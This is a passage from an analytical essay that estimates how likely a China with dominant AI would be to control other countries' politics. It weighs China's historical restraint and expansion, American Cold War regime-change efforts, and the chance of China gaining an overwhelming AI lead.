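| Start at 30%, with pressure over speech at 0.6 if the hypothesis is false | 25% | 37% |

The last row is there because multiplying the ratios assumes that the items are independent, and they are not. Fear for the Party's survival could explain both the pursuit of exiles and the pressure on foreign speech. Once we know that an unambitious China pursues exiles, we should put its chance of also pressuring foreign speech above 0.4, which makes that pressure weaker evidence of ambition. But dependence can also strengthen the evidence against ambition. China froze relations with Norway for six years over a prize, so it is evidently willing to accept losses for what it cares about. That makes its apparent indifference to Mongolia's elections more likely to be real.

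Level 5 cannot be more probable than level 4, because a state that rules another country directly also controls its politics. Level 5 is probably much less likely, since a dominant power that can get what it wants from a local government has little reason to replace that government.

### What dominance might change

The hypothesis is about a China far more powerful than it is now, so the case for raising the estimate depends on how that power would affect Beijing's choices.

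AI dominance would make it easier for China to control other countries. Outside powers have usually had to work through local allies who had plans of their own. In the 1970s China gave massive aid to the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979. Wang (2018), in *The Chinese Communist Party's Relationship with the Khmer Rouge in the 1970s*, reports that two recent studies nevertheless found Beijing unable to influence the movement, and he calls the relationship an ideological victory and a strategic failure. With advanced AI, a patron might read its client's messages, audit its accounts and run its police systems from a distance. Easier control does not show that Beijing wants control, but a weaker desire for it would be enough. A leadership with only a mild preference for friendly one-party states abroad might never mount an occupation, yet might accept one-party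 rule as a by-product of a software contract.

The threat of retaliation might also stop deterring Beijing. Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence could overcome even nuclear deterrence. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage them, and automated factories would build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Nobody knows whether any of this is feasible, but if it is, the United States could no longer protect its allies. This matters most, however, for countries such as Japan and Australia. Laos has never been able to retaliate against China, and nobody would go to war over a Chinese demand about Lao press law, so fear of retaliation cannot be the main reason Beijing has made no such demand.

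Third, Beijing might see threats in more places as its reach grew. *Why Great Powers Compete to Control International Institutions* (Owen 2025) argues that the typical government treats the survival of its type of regime as a core interest, and that great powers can shape international institutions to favour their own type. Its evidence comes from the interwar years. The same logic could apply to the domestic politics of countries that depend on Chinese AI. If hundreds of Chinese companies had built their business on the Chinese systems in Kenya's tax office, and a candidate promised to remove those systems, Beijing could regard the election as a matter of its own security.

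This third argument is the most convincing because it requires only the defensive motive that the record supports. If it is right, Beijing would press a country to exclude a hostile party or ban one newspaper, and leave the rest of its politics alone. The 14 grievances it gave Australia were of this kind. Enough such demands would satisfy the hypothesis, even if no Chinese official asked a foreign government to adopt Chinese institutions.

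### China's record of restraint

Panickssery thinks China's past conduct suggests that it would leave other countries alone. He writes that it has never attacked a country it does not border or covertly tried to overthrow a foreign government. By his count, it has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, and one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea, while the United States has more than 700 bases and a large network of allies. China spends 1.7% of its GDP on its armed forces, compared with 3.4% in the United States. It has compromised on almost all its border disputes in central and southeast Asia, often taking the smaller share, and it promises unconditionally never to use nuclear weapons first.

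Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A share of GDP measures the burden of military spending, not its size, and 1.7% of China's $17 trillion economy is about $290 billion a year. China's promise about nuclear weapons would mean little if it could win without them. China has 14 land neighbours, so many people would be in danger even if it continued to attack only neighbours.

The two historical claims are wrong. In 1410 or 1411 a Chinese fleet under Admiral Zheng He defeated the kingdom of Kotte in Sri Lanka, and a new king took the throne. Mao's government backed communist insurgents across Southeast Asia within living memory. The Communist Party of Malaya broadcast its *Voice of the Malayan Revolution* from Hunan province. A CIA report written after Burma's anti-Chinese riots of 1967 describes Chinese propaganda support for communist insurgents there, along with renewed political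 agitation among Burma's Chinese residents. Beijing reduced this support after it opened relations with the United States in 1972 and Deng Xiaoping adopted a more accommodating foreign policy later that decade.

Mao's China was far poorer than today's and still tried to undermine its neighbours' governments, so weakness alone is a poor explanation for Beijing's present restraint. This favours the 34% estimate over the 47% one. Someone defending the 47% estimate could reply that Mao had little foreign trade to lose, whereas Xi has a great deal, and that AI dominance would make trade partners easier to replace. The episode also shows how far a Chinese leadership's aims can shift within a decade. An AI lead that lasted 50 years would probably outlast Xi, and his conduct is a poor guide to what his successors would want.

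One objection Panickssery raises to his own case is that countries that become rich and militarily strong tend to become aggressive, however passive they seemed before. A European in 1895 might have dismissed American industrialisation because the United States had almost no army and rarely left its own continent. Three years later it defeated Spain and took the Philippines, Puerto Rico and Guam.

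China's own history offers some evidence that it becomes more expansionist as it grows stronger. Yuan-kang Wang's *Harmony and War* finds that rulers of the Song (960–1279) and Ming (1368–1644) dynasties adopted defensive strategies when China was weak and expansive ones when it was strong. Wang rejects the idea that Confucian culture made Chinese rulers pacifist. More recent evidence is less alarming, if Kang and colleagues are right that China's territorial claims have not grown with its economy. But economic growth has so far taken China only from weakness to something short of parity with America, and neither the Song nor the Ming dominated the whole world.

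A reader of Panickssery's article goes further and says that a China with a monopoly on superintelligence, which could take over the world easily and with almost no losses, would "obviously" do so. This argument rests mostly on the assumption that conquest would be easy, and it would apply to any government. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly in the late 1940s to conquer the Soviet Union, but this is only a partial test because it had too few bombs to make conquest easy. No country has ever had a monopoly that did, so neither side can cite a good example.

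### Internal traits and secure rulers

Beijing's intolerance of criticism already crosses borders at levels 1 and 2, so the objection that authoritarian rule is an internal trait, and therefore no threat to other countries, fails there. The objection is much harder to dismiss at level 4. *The Foreign Imposition of Domestic Institutions* (Owen 2002) identifies 198 cases between 1555 and 2000 in which a state used force to promote domestic institutions in another country. States with several types of regime did this, and they tended to promote their own institutions. A state's form of government is therefore a poor guide to whether it will impose institutions on other countries, though a better guide to which ones it will impose.

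Owen also found that impositions cluster in periods of high ideological tension and international insecurity. This supports a warning about the security dilemma that often accompanies the objection. In a security dilemma, one state's defensive measures look aggressive to another and provoke a response. A hostile race for AI could push Beijing to secure friendly governments abroad before America does. The most dangerous period would then be the race itself, or the first years of a lead that others might still overturn. A China that no longer feared any rival would lack one of the conditions under which great powers have usually imposed institutions on smaller states.

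If insecurity drives imposition, it may drive repression too. Rulers whom nobody could overthrow would have less to fear from a protest or an exile's video channel, so they might tolerate more of both. Beijing imposed the security law on Hong Kong only after mass protests there had challenged its authority, which gives this idea some support.

But authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed control once firmly established. China grew much richer and stronger in the 2010s, yet its repression of Uyghurs increased at home and abroad. Local police may also continue the repression out of habit or to meet targets, since officers whose job is to find threats seldom report that there are none. If AI makes surveillance nearly free, even a slight fear would be enough to keep it going. The hopeful argument justifies lowering the 90% for the first three levels by only a few points. It deserves more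 weight at level 4, where Beijing has shown less interest.

### How other powers have used dominance

Advocates of the lock-in premise want democracies to lead, so the conduct of other dominant powers is relevant, and the United States is the obvious case. *Covert Regime Change*, by the political scientist Lindsay O'Rourke, lists 64 covert and six overt American attempts to change foreign governments during the Cold War, more than one a year. The targets included elected leaders such as Guatemala's president in 1954. American officials generally justified these operations as defence against Soviet influence. A defensive motive combined with worldwide reach produced a great deal of interference at level 4. Under the argument about widening threats, an AI-dominant China would behave the same way.

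According to War on the Rocks (2019), O'Rourke found that covert interventions failed more than 60% of the time, most did not stay secret, and many had unforeseen consequences. Imposing democracy openly has also proved difficult. *Forced to Be Free?*, an article in *International Security*, argues that regime change imposed from abroad rarely leads to democracy, although optimists can point to West Germany and Japan after 1945. This record is only partly reassuring about China, because democracy needs the cooperation of millions of voters, as well as parties and judges, while a foreign patron can keep an autocrat in power by helping a much smaller group.

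Owen's 198 cases and O'Rourke's 70 suggest that strong states interfere in weaker ones often enough to justify starting the estimate above 30%. Starting at 50% would give 54% or 68%. However, neither list can supply a rate, because both leave out the occasions when a strong state could have intervened and didn't. The United States and the Soviet Union were also competing to spread rival systems, while Beijing works with whatever government it finds. A starting figure between 30% and 50% seems reasonable, which puts the result between about a third and two-thirds.

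Influence can also spread without any demand. In *From Shocks to Waves* (2014), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky argues that abrupt shifts in power among leading states shaped the twentieth century's waves of democracy, fascism and communism. He describes three mechanisms:

- Coercion, in which a victorious power imposes a regime on another country.
- Influence, in which a rising power quickly expands its networks of trade and patronage.
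- Emulation, in which foreigners copy a system that appears to have succeeded.

Only coercion requires a rising power to want control over other countries' politics. If China suddenly overtook America, autocracy would probably spread through the contracts Beijing signed and the admiration it won, even if Beijing never asked for it. Reviewers of Gunitsky's book in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable asked whether the end of the Cold War was unique, since no major war caused it. An AI-driven shift might also happen without a war, in which case it would resemble the least typical of his cases.

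Judging by past conduct, the United States looks more likely than China to interfere in how other countries govern themselves. Those who prefer an American lead need to argue that America would impose something better, or that its institutions would restrain it. Erich Grunewald, commenting on Tomás B.'s LessWrong post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (2025), lists voters, a free press, judges and non-profit organisations as restraints that are much weaker in China. These restraints have worked before. American courts limited presidents' powers during the Cold War, and journalists exposed several covert operations.

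Another commenter, sanyer, replies that whoever controlled a superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in their country, undermining the checks that make it a democracy. If that is right, the difference between an American and a Chinese lead depends on whether American institutions could prevent a few people from gaining control of the technology. The difference would also matter less to a Kenyan, who has no vote in either country, than to an American. Still, a Kenyan could expect to learn more about what Washington was doing in Nairobi than about what Beijing was doing there.

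### Whether China could get so far ahead

Every estimate so far depends on a lead large enough to remove resistance. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, thinks such a lead is unlikely for either country. Chinese laboratories tend to trail American ones by only months, which shows how quickly a follower can copy a leader. He also notes that many scientists who built the first atomic bomb expected a lasting American advantage, but the Soviet Union ended the monopoly after four years.

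Aschenbrenner disagrees because he expects AI systems to take over AI research and improve themselves rapidly. In that case, he argues, a lead of a few months could be the difference between roughly human-level systems and vastly superhuman ones, and a rival would have no time to catch up. The dispute depends on how fast AI would improve itself and how easily rivals could steal the results. Aschenbrenner warns that China could steal American algorithms, or even a finished model. Such theft would let China catch up with America but would not put China years ahead.

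China would also need to overcome a shortage of computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis that estimates Huawei's output, measured by total processing performance, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stressing how well export controls work, but executives at Chinese laboratories also complain about a lack of chips. China's main advantage is in construction. Aschenbrenner estimates that in a decade it added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. An overwhelming Chinese lead would probably require some combination of stolen models, abundant power, a breakthrough in chipmaking and a serious American failure.

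Suppose the chance of all that is between 5% and 20%. Multiplying by the 34% and 47% estimates gives a roughly 2% to 9% chance that China gains such a lead and then uses it to change how several other countries govern themselves. These figures are only illustrative, like the ones they come from. A 2% chance of something that might last for generations can still be a good reason for precautions, but a policy that tries to reduce that risk but makes war more likely might do more harm than good.

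Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It expects a continuing contest in which either side can gain or lose ground. China could still dominate particular countries without being ahead of America, for example by supplying Laos with AI that Laos cannot replace. Drexel notes that cheap Chinese models and Chinese "smart city" systems are already spreading in poorer countries. American suppliers would give some governments an alternative, which they could use to resist Chinese demands. Others, like Thailand in the Uyghur case, might depend too much on trade with China to accept it.
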